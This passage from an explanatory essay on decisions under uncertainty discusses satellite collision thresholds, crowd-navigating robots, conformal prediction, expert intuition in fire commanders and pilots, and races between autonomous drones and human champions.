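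*Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) tested another cautious rule on 76,225 encounters from NASA's records. The rule assumes a collision unless the data contradict that assumption strongly enough. With the cut-off at 1 in 10,000 for both methods, the cautious rule flagged 11,576 encounters and the ordinary probability calculation flagged 315. With all the position uncertainties reduced tenfold, the cautious rule flagged only 1,791. Much of the extra caution was therefore a response to poor tracking. None of the encounters ended in a collision, so the comparison cannot show whether either method would have caught one.

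NASA (2026) still recommends the ordinary probability and the 1-in-10,000 threshold in the August edition of its collision-avoidance handbook. It allows operators to use a more cautious method and tells them to check whether the tracking data are good enough to act on.

A person would be unlikely to conclude that a satellite had become safer because a radar had failed. But no one can see the encounter coming, and an analyst has only the same estimates as the computer. People can add the judgement that the data are too poor to show whether the satellite is safe, and with satellites there is usually time to ask for more data.

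### The robot that stops in a crowd

A planner can also fail by overestimating danger. A robot that forecasts each person's path separately must allow for a range of positions that person might reach in the next few seconds. In a dense crowd, these ranges soon cover all the free floor. Every way forward then exceeds the planner's risk limit, and the robot stops or makes a long detour. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause analysed this failure, known as the freezing robot problem, in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

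More accurate forecasts would help, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot could know every person's path exactly and still freeze. In a dense crowd, the paths people would take without the robot may leave no gap wide enough for it. Pedestrians get through because others slow down or turn a shoulder to make room, and a forecast that treats everyone else's path as fixed leaves out those movements.

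Trautman and Krause's remedy was to forecast the robot and the people together. Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate forecast $p_i(f_i)$ for each person's path $f_i$ and another for the robot's path $f_R$. It then multiplies them by an interaction factor $\psi$:

$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\ \propto\ \psi(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\;p_R(f_R)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i(f_i)$$

The factor is near zero when any two paths come too close at the same moment, and near one otherwise. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and follows its own part of it. In that combination people move aside a little, because combinations that end in a collision have almost no probability.

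Suppose a gap between two walkers has a 30% chance of closing if they ignore the robot, and walkers make room 98% of the time. The chance that the robot finds the gap closed is then 0.6%. A planner with a 1% limit would refuse the gap under the separate forecast, which gives 30%, and enter it under the joint forecast, which gives 0.6%. If walkers made room only 95% of the time, the chance would be 1.5% and the robot should wait, so the joint forecast depends on a good estimate of how cooperative people are.

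Trautman, Ma, Murray and Krause later tested the approach in 488 runs through dense crowds. At densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre, their best version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) instead predicts where pedestrians are about to hem the robot in and steers around that area. It reports over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in difficult scenarios.

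Ignoring uncertainty also keeps a robot moving, but it is a worse method. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier planner that outperformed its rivals but collided with pedestrians because it did not account for uncertainty about where they were heading.

Joint forecasting also works best when people are already walking. A group standing in a doorway may not notice that anyone wants to pass. For such cases, *L2B* (2020) describes a robot that can ask pedestrians to clear a path, though this makes them somewhat less comfortable. *Safe mobility support system using crowd mapping and avoidance route planning* (2026) still calls navigation through crowds extremely challenging for mobile robots.

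Most people avoid this failure every day, on foot and when merging into slow traffic, because they expect others to give way and watch whether they do. At motorway speed the same expectation is more dangerous, since a driver who wrongly counts on being let in may have no time to back out. Leung and colleagues tested a controller that runs beneath a probabilistic planner and keeps an escape route open in case the other driver doesn't cooperate.

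### Events that the model leaves out

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for doing so. A burst tyre is a risk, because fleet operators have records of how often tyres burst. No such records exist for a combination of events that has never occurred. A planner still needs a probability for that combination, and the probability is zero if the designers did not think of it.

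Bayesian updating can't correct that zero, because it only moves probability among the situations already on the list. Suppose a car's software recognises only two kinds of object in the road, plastic bags and pedestrians, and treats them as equally likely. A mattress falls off a lorry and produces a sensor reading that a bag would produce once in 10,000 times and a pedestrian once in a million. After scaling the results to add up to one, the software gives the bag a 99% probability. The scaling discards the most useful information, which is that the reading was very unlikely for either object.

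A learned policy may have no such list, but it has a similar weakness. A neural network outputs an action for any input, even one unlike anything in its training, and the action may give no sign that anything is wrong.

The calculation can also omit a fact about the vehicle itself. Leung and colleagues computed their escape routes as if the car's steering could change instantly, but it takes about a second to swing from one limit to the other. The computed safety margin, about half a metre when the cars were side by side, could fall to 30 cm below zero within a few tenths of a second. A negative margin means that the other driver, acting in the worst possible way, could have forced a collision. The test car still avoided the other one, but its safety was no longer guaranteed.

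A larger margin would have pushed the car out of its lane from the start. The better fix is to add steering speed to the model, along with the equivalent variable for the other car. If each new variable had nine grid points, like most of the existing ones, the 16-hour computation would take about six days with one new variable and nearly two months with both.

### Planning for a model that may be wrong

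Worst-case planning of this kind replaces probabilities with limits, such as the hardest another car can brake. This suits Knight's uncertainty better, since limits are often easier to establish than probabilities. It gives no protection when the limits are wrong, and generous limits can bring back the freezing problem. Leung and colleagues accept that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may be unrealistic. They suggest that a car with no safe option should choose the least severe collision, such as a slow or glancing one.

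Other planners keep the probabilities but give more weight to bad outcomes. A common measure is conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. In the earlier braking example, with a 0.3% chance of an obstacle, the car carried on because that had the lower expected cost. Over the worst 1% of outcomes, carrying on has an average cost of 300, because three-tenths of those outcomes are collisions with a cost of 1,000 each. Braking has an average cost of 201, because all of those outcomes are rear-end crashes with a cost of 201 each, including the cost of braking itself. By this measure, the car should brake. Over the worst 5%, however, the averages are 60 for carrying on and 81 for braking, so the car should carry on.

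Somebody has to choose $\alpha$, just as with the penalties. A tail measure can also only give weight to dangers that the model contains, so if the mattress has a probability of zero, it contributes nothing to the worst 1% either.

Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide how much room a forecast needs. Engineers collect $n$ cases in which they know both the forecast and what happened, and sort the errors by size. They then take the error in position

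$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and $\alpha$ = 1%, that is the 990th smallest error. If it is 1.8 m, a planner that keeps 1.8 m from a pedestrian's forecast position has allowed for the next error with at least 99% probability. The forecasting method can be as crude as the engineers like, though a crude one will produce a larger distance and may leave the vehicle nowhere to go.

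The guarantee holds only if the new case comes from the same mix of situations as the old ones. A new city or a snowstorm can break that condition, and so can the vehicle itself if people walk differently around it. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so the method could be right 99% of the time overall but usually wrong at crash scenes. Smaller risk limits need more data, and a limit of one in a million takes at least 999,999 past cases.

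Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a more direct way to handle the mattress. Before scaling its probabilities, the software can check how likely the reading was under each situation it models, and slow the car if the reading was very unlikely under all of them. A more sensitive detector misses fewer dangerous inputs but slows the car for more harmless ones. Unusual situations can also produce familiar-looking inputs. A life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van resembles many real cyclists, so a test for unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to detect it.

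Most drivers would see at once from the photograph that a mattress working loose on a roof rack may soon be in the road, because they can draw on what they know about vans and mattresses from outside driving. A person with several seconds to think therefore has a good chance of avoiding this failure, but a driver with less than one second can do little more than brake or swerve, and may choose the wrong one.

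### Answers that arrive too late

All these precautions take computing time. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 30 m/s with a stalled lorry 90 m ahead, has under 0.9 seconds to begin braking. If its planner can simulate 100 possible futures in 0.05 seconds, that is fast enough but too few to catch rare hazards reliably. Simulating 1,000 is much safer but takes half a second. Simulating 10,000 would make missing a rare hazard almost impossible but takes 5 seconds, and the car reaches the lorry after 3. In principle, a planner should keep computing only while the expected improvement in its choice outweighs the harm from the delay.

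Engineers deal with deadlines partly by using methods that can stop at any moment. The search algorithm that Gupta and colleagues used extends its tree of possible futures step by step, keeping an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for each branch. When time runs out, the vehicle takes the best action found so far. To improve the early answers, the researchers computed routes to the goal around all the fixed obstacles separately from the main search, so the planner had a sensible default path from any position it considered.

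Pairing a slow planner with a fast safety controller, as Leung and colleagues did, also helps. For their tests, they scaled a motorway scenario down from an average of about 28 m/s to 8 m/s. At 8 m/s, the car travels about 2 m between plans and 8 cm between safety controller updates. At 28 m/s, those distances would be 7 m and 28 cm, so success at the lower speed does not show that the system would work on a motorway.

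Satellite operators face the same choice over days. In the encounters that Hejduk and colleagues studied, the ordinary threshold required 59 manoeuvres three days before closest approach but only 33 one day before. Waiting avoids many unnecessary manoeuvres, but NASA warns that a late manoeuvre usually must be larger. It offers no general rule for when to manoeuvre, and says that practical matters such as who will be on duty often decide the timing.

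People handle that kind of deadline reasonably well but do badly with the lorry, because a surprised driver often needs more than a second to start braking. An attentive driver who had noticed the traffic ahead bunching up might already have slowed down, and would then have more than 0.9 seconds.

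## When trained human intuition is reliable at speed

Drivers who slow down because the traffic ahead is bunching up have rarely compared several manoeuvres or worked out any odds. Many people who make urgent decisions for a living describe their work similarly. When the psychologist Gary Klein began studying fire commanders, the first one he interviewed told him "I don't make decisions" and said he just followed protocol, according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025).

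### Fire commanders and the first workable plan

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. Each commander described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and went through them again, asking what the commander had noticed at each point, what else he might have done, and why he acted as he did.

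The 32 incidents contained 156 points where at least two courses of action were open. In 127 of these cases, the commanders described recognising a familiar kind of situation and knowing what to do. They compared options in 18 cases and had to devise something new in 11. The researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two options and compare those. By their own estimates, the commanders made 132 of the decisions in under a minute.

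Klein's team built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. A commander recognises the kind of situation he is in, which brings to mind a usual response and an expectation of what should happen next. If there is time, he imagines carrying out the response, and if it seems to work, he acts. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the plan, or drops it and considers the next most familiar one. He looks for a plan that works rather than the best one, so he nearly always has an action ready.

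In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and turning her over would have endangered everyone. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason and could not think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered that the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders fasten from behind, and he decided to use one. The whole decision took less than a minute. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped out of the belt, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

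The expectations can be as useful as the plan. Another commander led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was getting very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water did not fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

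The commanders were relying on memory, and 13 of the 32 incidents were more than a year old. They often could not name an alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers suggested some, including options only a novice would consider. Nobody measured whether two researchers would classify the same decision in the same way. Commanders may also have compared options without being aware of it, which no interview can rule out. Most importantly, the researchers did not judge whether the decisions were correct, so the 127 cases show how often experts report recognition but not how often it succeeds. Still, the result contradicted the researchers' expectations, and Kahneman and Klein report that later studies found the same pattern in military command and on offshore oil installations.

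Fire commanders also have more time than drivers. One commander spent a few seconds picturing how his crew would lift an injured motorist out of a wrecked car, then pictured it again to be sure. A driver who comes upon a stalled lorry at motorway speed may have time to recognise the situation and make the usual response, but hardly any time to imagine how that response will turn out.

### Catching a ball without predicting its path

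Some fast skills need even less thought. A fielder can use the gaze heuristic to catch a high ball without estimating its speed, its direction and the wind to compute where it will land. In the usual version, described in *The power of heuristics* (Collins, 2014), fielders run so as to keep their angle of gaze to the ball constant, which leads them to the landing point.

That version suits a ball that is already high. A slightly different rule covers the whole flight. Suppose the ball is in the air for a time $T$ and the fielder is running at a steady speed that will bring them to the landing point just as the ball arrives. If the horizontal gap between them closes at speed $c$, the gap at time $t$ is $c(T-t)$. Ignoring air resistance, the ball's height above the fielder's eyes is $\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The angle $\alpha$ at which the fielder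 looks up therefore satisfies

$$\tan\alpha=\frac{\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t)}{c\,(T-t)}=\frac{g\,t}{2c}$$

When a fielder is on course to catch the ball, the tangent of the angle rises at a steady rate. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will go over the fielder's head, and if the rise slows down, the ball will drop in front. The fielder can correct for either without knowing $T$, $c$ or the landing point.

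Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes tested this in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball or Only How to Get There?* (1996). They filmed skilled fielders running forwards or backwards to catch balls from a machine 45 m away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the ball's apparent rise steady. They passed through the landing point just as the ball came down, although someone who had computed that point could have run there and waited. In *Catching Fly Balls in Virtual Reality* (2009), Fink, Foo and Warren altered the ball's path in mid-flight, and the catchers' movements again followed the changing angle rather than a path predicted from the start of the flight.

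A pursuer can use a similar rule to intercept a moving target, by keeping it at a constant bearing. *The Gaze Heuristic* (Hamlin, 2017) credits Britain's Royal Air Force with discovering this by accident just before the Second World War. The German air force never found it. According to Stafford's *Interception at 10,000 miles an hour*, German ground controllers instead talked the pilot through continuous course changes, and a single pursuit could occupy 80 people.

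A driver or pilot avoids a collision by applying the rule in reverse and making sure the bearing changes. Suppose a car is 90 m from a crossroads at 30 m/s, and a van on the other road is 60 m away at 20 m/s. Both will arrive in 3 seconds. The car's driver sees the van about 34 degrees to one side, and that angle stays the same until they collide. If the van had started 80 m away, it would have appeared at 42 degrees, then at 45 degrees after one second and 53 degrees after two, and the car would have crossed first.

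The rule has several limits. A vehicle on a collision course stays still in the driver's field of view, which makes it easy to overlook, and a windscreen pillar can hide it the whole way. According to *When hawks attack*, a study of hunting goshawks, keeping a constant bearing is the quickest way to reach a target only if the target holds its speed and course and the pursuer is fast enough. Prey that dodges or a van that brakes violates the first condition. A driver also can't tell from a constant bearing whether to brake or swerve, or whether a lorry is close behind. Gigerenzer and Gray (2017) compare heuristics to hammers and screwdrivers, each made for a different job, and see intelligence as choosing the right one.

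### The odds behind a reaching movement

The gaze heuristic doesn't use probability, but other experiments suggest that people learn odds through practice and use them without noticing. Körding and Wolpert (2004), in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, asked ten people to reach for a target 20 cm away with a finger they could not see. A cursor represented the finger, but on each reach the computer shifted it sideways by a different amount, on average 1 cm to the right with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the reach, the computer either showed the cursor for a tenth of a second, sometimes sharp and sometimes blurred into a cloud, or did not show it at all.

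Each person made 2,000 reaches, and the researchers analysed the last 1,000. When no cursor appeared, people aimed 0.97 cm to the left of the target, so they had learned the average shift almost exactly. When it did appear, Bayes' rule prescribes a weighted average of the usual shift and the shift they saw, $x_{\text{seen}}$:

$$x_{\text{estimate}}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seen}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{seen}}^2+\sigma_{\text{usual}}^2}\,(1\text{ cm})+\frac{\sigma_{\text{usual}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{seen}}^2+\sigma_{\text{usual}}^2}\,x_{\text{seen}}$$

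Here $\sigma_{\text{usual}}$ is the 0.5 cm spread of the shifts and $\sigma_{\text{seen}}$ is the uncertainty of the glimpse. Körding and Wolpert estimated this uncertainty from people's errors at 0.36 cm for the sharp cursor and 0.67 and 0.8 cm for the two levels of blur. If the cursor appears to be 2 cm to the right, the formula gives estimates of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.28 cm, because the person should rely more on what usually happens when the view is worse.

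People behaved in this way, with the pull towards 1 cm growing as the glimpse became more blurred. This ruled out two simpler explanations. If people had trusted the glimpse completely, they would have hit the target on average, however blurred the glimpse was. If they had memorised a correction for each cursor position, the pull would have been equally strong at every level of blur, because they saw where they ended up only after sharp glimpses. Six other people learned a harder pattern, in which the shifts clustered around two values 4 cm apart.

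The uncertainty figures come from the same errors that the formula is meant to explain, so they can't confirm it independently, and Körding and Wolpert say only that the match is qualitative. Even so, the results make the usual contrast between calculating odds and trusting intuition less sharp. None of the ten people had noticed that the cursor was shifted, yet they adjusted their movements for the average shift and for how clearly they had seen the cursor. A driver's unease at a foggy junction may be a similar mixture of past experience and poor evidence, although steering a car is very different from reaching for a dot. The experiment also tested only how people estimate a position, while an odds-based decision also requires weighing a small chance of a crash against the drawbacks of braking.

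If intuition works like this, it can also fail when the odds it relies on are wrong. Suppose the average shift suddenly changed to 1 cm to the left. With the blurriest cursor, someone still using the old odds would on average correct for a shift of 0.44 cm to the right and miss by 1.44 cm, compared with 1 cm if they made no correction. People also learn little about rare events from practice. A thousand reaches are enough to learn an average shift, but a driver could cover a thousand stretches of road without meeting a hazard that occurs on one stretch in 10,000.

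### Where expert drone pilots look

Expert pilots avoid much of the time pressure by looking ahead. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 21 experienced drone pilots looked while flying figure-eight courses with ten gates, in a simulator that professionals use for training. On average, the pilots first looked at a gate 1.5 seconds and 16 m before reaching it, usually as soon as they had passed the previous one. They looked at the part of the gate nearest the inside of the coming turn. About 220 milliseconds after their gaze moved, they turned the drone's thrust in the same direction.

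At the top speed of the drone that Song and colleagues flew, a pilot's 220-millisecond delay amounts to 6.6 m of flight, more than five times the distance that drone covers during its own simulated delay. But a pilot who looks at a gate 1.5 seconds before reaching it still has almost 1.3 seconds after the delay to make corrections. Before collisions, the pilots tended to look at the gate later than in comparable clean laps. The late look may have caused the crash, or an awkward approach may have caused both.

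The 220 milliseconds is the lag at which the pilots' gaze and thrust matched most closely. They flew the same courses repeatedly, with no opponents and simplified aerodynamics, so the figure should not be read as a reaction time to surprises. Earlier studies of ordinary driving found a lag of 300 to 400 milliseconds between gaze and steering. A driver who is looking the wrong way when a hazard appears needs longer to respond, because they have to find it first.

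Flying from gate to gate also divides a hard problem into easier ones. *Subgoal Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Guidance* (Feit and Mettler, 2020) describes this as a general habit of skilled people, who accept a good enough route and reuse familiar manoeuvres between intermediate goals. Feit and Mettler built a planner on the same principle, and in simulation it found better paths with less computing than a standard method. However, the planner needs a complete map of the obstacles, which is available to a drone racer but not to a driver in traffic.

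### When to trust an expert

Gary Klein admired the judgement of fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had shown how often confident experts are wrong, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. People can learn such cues even when chance affects the outcome, as poker players do when they learn to recognise good bets despite losing many of them.

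An expert's confidence does not make an intuition reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

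Racing meets both conditions very well. The gates stay where they are, and every mistake immediately slows the racer. Over five two-minute runs, the pilots Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza studied cut their average best lap from 13.8 to 11.9 seconds, with no significant change in the number of collisions. The same regularity helps machines, which have since beaten champions in several kinds of race. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to have an advantage in highly predictable settings because a person's attention sometimes lapses.

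Routine flying meets the conditions for reliable intuition in some judgements but not in others. Pilots make hundreds of landings and find out within seconds whether they judged each one well, though they get less practice at anything the autopilot does for them. But most pilots who fly on into worsening weather arrive safely, so experience may teach them that the risk is smaller than it is. Drivers who follow too closely get the same false reassurance, because they rarely crash.

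In a rare emergency, the cues may be clear but the person has had no chance to learn them. Simulators can provide practice for anticipated emergencies if the simulated cues are realistic. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some parts of a job and not others. A pilot making an emergency landing may have practised landing thousands of times but never practised for the emergency. Even then, an expert may notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is, as the commander in the burning house did. He could respond safely by leaving, and a driver can often slow down, but a pilot has to keep flying while working out the problem.

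### Experts, formulas and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the experts had. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies. The formulas did better in 63, the experts in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

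Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and then built a formula that imitated each clinician. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it copied. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same test results.

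Meehl allowed an exception for rare, decisive facts that a formula leaves out. If a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it, because the formula has no variable for broken legs and too few recorded cases to add one. A driver may know something equally decisive, such as that a flood not yet on any map has closed the road ahead.

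People too often believe they have found an exception that justifies overruling a formula. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) concluded that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula introduced more errors than they corrected. In a hypothetical example, a formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert knows a decisive fact in 50 of the 100 cases it gets wrong. Overruling the formula in only those 50 cases raises the score to 950. If the expert also overrules it in 95 other cases, chosen on hunches no better than chance, 90 correct predictions become wrong and 5 wrong ones become correct. The score falls to 865, below the formula's original 900. Overruling yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overruled.

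The clinicians' poor record is little reason to doubt that an experienced driver can hold a lane or judge a bend. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's own observation that all but one of the early studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. The cues to such outcomes are weak, and the forecaster learns the result months later or never. A driver who turns the wheel sees the effect almost at once, and Kahneman and Klein think that people usually find simple, reliable cues if they get enough practice and rapid feedback.

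The findings apply better to a driver's judgement of rare risks, such as whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked lorry. Drivers seldom learn about the dangers they narrowly missed, so in this respect they are more like Meehl's clinicians. The warning about broken legs also applies to anyone who can overrule an automated vehicle. A supervisor who brakes because a police officer is waving has a decisive fact, but one who brakes because the car's path feels wrong may not. An operator could test whether such interventions help by replaying each one in simulation and counting how often they prevented a crash and how often they created a danger.

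## Races between autonomous vehicles and human champions

Champion racers have the kind of intuition that Kahneman and Klein would trust, so races compare automation with people performing close to their best. Most of the evidence comes from small four-propeller racing drones. A human pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's front camera and must steer it by remote control through a series of gates in order.

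Until recently, people won these races easily. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) gives the top speed at the first autonomous drone competition, in 2016, as 0.6 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. In 2019 a team from Delft University of Technology won a $1 million prize for the best autonomous drone, then raced it against the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher. Fortune (2019) reported that the drone took 11 seconds to finish the course and Kocher took six.

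### Swift

In 2022 a drone called Swift raced three human champions in a laboratory at the University of Zurich. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a course with seven gates and a 75 m lap, and races of three laps. The pilots flew drones of the same weight, shape and power as Swift, and had a week to practise.

Swift estimated its position by tracking its movement with camera images and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Small errors in this method add up, so Swift also used a neural network to detect the corners of the gates 30 times a second and calculated its position from those corners and a map of the course. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merged the two estimates. A small policy network then set the thrust and the rate of rotation, the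 same commands a human pilot gives.

Swift's policy was trained in simulation, so most of the weighing of outcomes happened before the race. It was rewarded for moving towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view. To reduce the mismatch between simulation and reality, the researchers flew the drone round the real course while fixed cameras measured its true position. They recorded how far Swift's estimates and the simulated physics differed from the real flight, added similar errors to the simulator, and continued training the policy in it.

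Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. This total of 15 wins in 25 races is not decisive, because an evenly matched competitor would win at least 15 about 21% of the time. The lap times are better evidence because there are hundreds of them. In time trials, Swift's median lap was 5.52 seconds, and the human pilots' medians ranged from 5.76 to 6.80. Swift also flew the fastest race, in 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than Vanover's best.

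Part of this lead came from quicker reactions. Swift left the starting podium an average of 120 milliseconds before the human pilots, and its delay between sensing and acting was 40 milliseconds, compared with the 220 that Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza measured in experts. Swift also turned more tightly. In the split-S, where a drone flies through an upper gate and then dives back through a lower one, the human pilots were faster at the beginning and end of the manoeuvre but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the policy optimised its path over a longer stretch than human pilots, who plan no more than about one gate ahead. The lap data alone can't confirm this hypothesis.

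Swift lost four races after colliding with its opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and only two because it was slower. It had no information about the other drone, so it flew for the fastest expected time whether it was far ahead or far behind. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of a crash, and Swift might have avoided some of its crashes by doing the same.

The vision system also depended on the course looking as it had during training, and in the 2022 races the researchers controlled the lighting, the course and the drones. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift could fail if a change in the light greatly altered the appearance of the gates and the hall. Human pilots cope with such changes. More varied training images would probably help Swift do the same.

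### MonoRace in Abu Dhabi

At an independent contest in April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League supplied the drones, designed the course and banned any outside help with positioning. Each race was two laps of a course with 11 gates, whose openings were 1.5 m wide. The Delft team won with its MonoRace system, and the journal Science Robotics published the details in October 2026.

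MonoRace used one camera and one set of inertial sensors. A neural network picked out the gates in each image, and the software worked out the drone's position from the corners of the gates and their known locations. The policy was a tiny neural network with three layers of 64 neurons. It sent commands to the four motors 500 times a second, without the intermediate controller that most drones use to turn a desired rotation into motor speeds. The drone reached 28 m/s, or about 100 km/h.

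After winning the time trial for autonomous drones, MonoRace entered a knockout tournament against people. These are the organisers' times for its three rounds:

| Round | MonoRace | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | Vicent Mayans, no time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | Killian Rousseau, no time |
| Final | no time | Yuki Hashimoto, no time |

MonoRace won all three rounds, but none of the human pilots it beat has a finishing time for the race against it. It was still almost certainly the fastest competitor. In their other heats, Rousseau recorded 24.07 and 19.71 seconds and Hashimoto 23.06 and 20.74, all well behind MonoRace's 16.59. But the results depended mostly on who could finish. In at least five heats only the winner recorded a time, and in three of those a person beat another team's drone.

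It is unclear how MonoRace won the final. Bahnam and colleagues list no time for either finalist, which suggests that both crashed. Yet Robin Ferede, a member of the same team, told the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) that the drone "crossed the finish line first". The timing system may have missed the finish. Alternatively, both drones may have crashed and the one that had flown further won. That was the rule in Swift's races, but it is not clear from the published accounts whether Abu Dhabi used it. MonoRace is the winner in all the accounts, but this race is poor evidence that the drone could beat a champion who also finished.

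### Choosing how much to risk

The Delft team brought several policies to Abu Dhabi and named each one after its best time. M16 had completed the course in 16 seconds and M23 in 23. The policies differed in their rewards and in how much the simulated drone varied during training. For M23, the team varied nearly every property by 50%, so the policy had to learn to fly a wide range of drones. For M16, it varied several of them by only 15 or 20%. A policy trained on a narrower range can fly closer to the drone's limits, but it has less margin for error if the real drone differs from the simulated ones.

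M23 was the most reliable, succeeding in about 38 of 43 flights, and most of its failures came from hardware or software still under development. M17 succeeded in five of seven. The better choice depends on the contest. In the time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest run counted. At M17's success rate, a team making three attempts has about a 98% chance of at least one clean run, so a single crash matters little. Winning the knockout could require three clean runs in a row, which has a 36% chance at M17's success rate and 69% at M23's. But M23's best time was at least 23 seconds, and Hashimoto had flown the course in 20.74, so a team that chose M23 would have been relying on its opponents to crash.

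These percentages come from very few flights. They also make M17 look worse than it was by the end, because the team traced both of its crashes to one fault and largely corrected it. The drone's accelerometers could measure up to 16 times the acceleration of gravity. Hard turns and vibration exceeded that limit and made the readings very inaccurate. The drone then miscalculated its position and hit a gate. To correct this, the team had the software predict the acceleration from the motor speeds and a model of the drone. When the prediction and the reading differed by more than 22 m/s², the software used the prediction instead. M17 completed all three of its flights with this correction.

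The problem did not appear in simulation, where every policy, fast or slow, succeeded about 90% of the time. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulator did not reproduce the position errors that caused some of the real crashes. A team that chose its policy by simulated crash rate would have had almost no reason to prefer a slower one.

### Minchan Kim's win in 2026

A human won the title back in the league's second season. In January 2026 the world champion Minchan Kim raced a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi research centre, in a best-of-nine match. Each won four of the first eight heats. In the ninth, the drone clipped a gate and could not continue, so Kim won 5–4.

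TII's drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, 12.032 seconds, ahead of the Delft team's 12.832, according to the news agency Bernama. Kim seems to have accepted that it was fast and planned around it. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes him letting it lead in the early heats and flying clean laps until it crashed. Accounts of the last heat differ. Dajani writes that Kim was following the drone closely enough to worry about its turbulence, while DroneDJ (2026) writes that he was leading. The drone hit a gate, which gave Kim the win if he was behind, but he might have won anyway if he was already ahead.

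A 5–4 result is too close to show which of them was better. Together with the Delft win nine months earlier, it suggests that the best drones and the best pilots were closely matched, that the drones were usually faster, and that crashes decided the outcome.

### Racing against several drones at once

A drone that flies well alone can do badly when racing against others. In a four-drone race at the 2025 event, MonoRace, which could not detect other drones, caught up with one of the slowest competitors at much higher speed and flew into it. At the 2026 event, four autonomous drones took off together. Dajani reports that two clipped gates almost immediately, one spiralled off course and one finished.

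*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained at the University of Zurich to race against other drones. In training, it faced up to three opponents. Three-quarters of the time these were earlier versions of itself, and otherwise they came from a fixed group of 20 different policies, including some that did not react to other drones. The reward included a penalty for flying too close to another drone and a small bonus for being ahead. The simulator also reproduced the downward wind from other drones' propellers.

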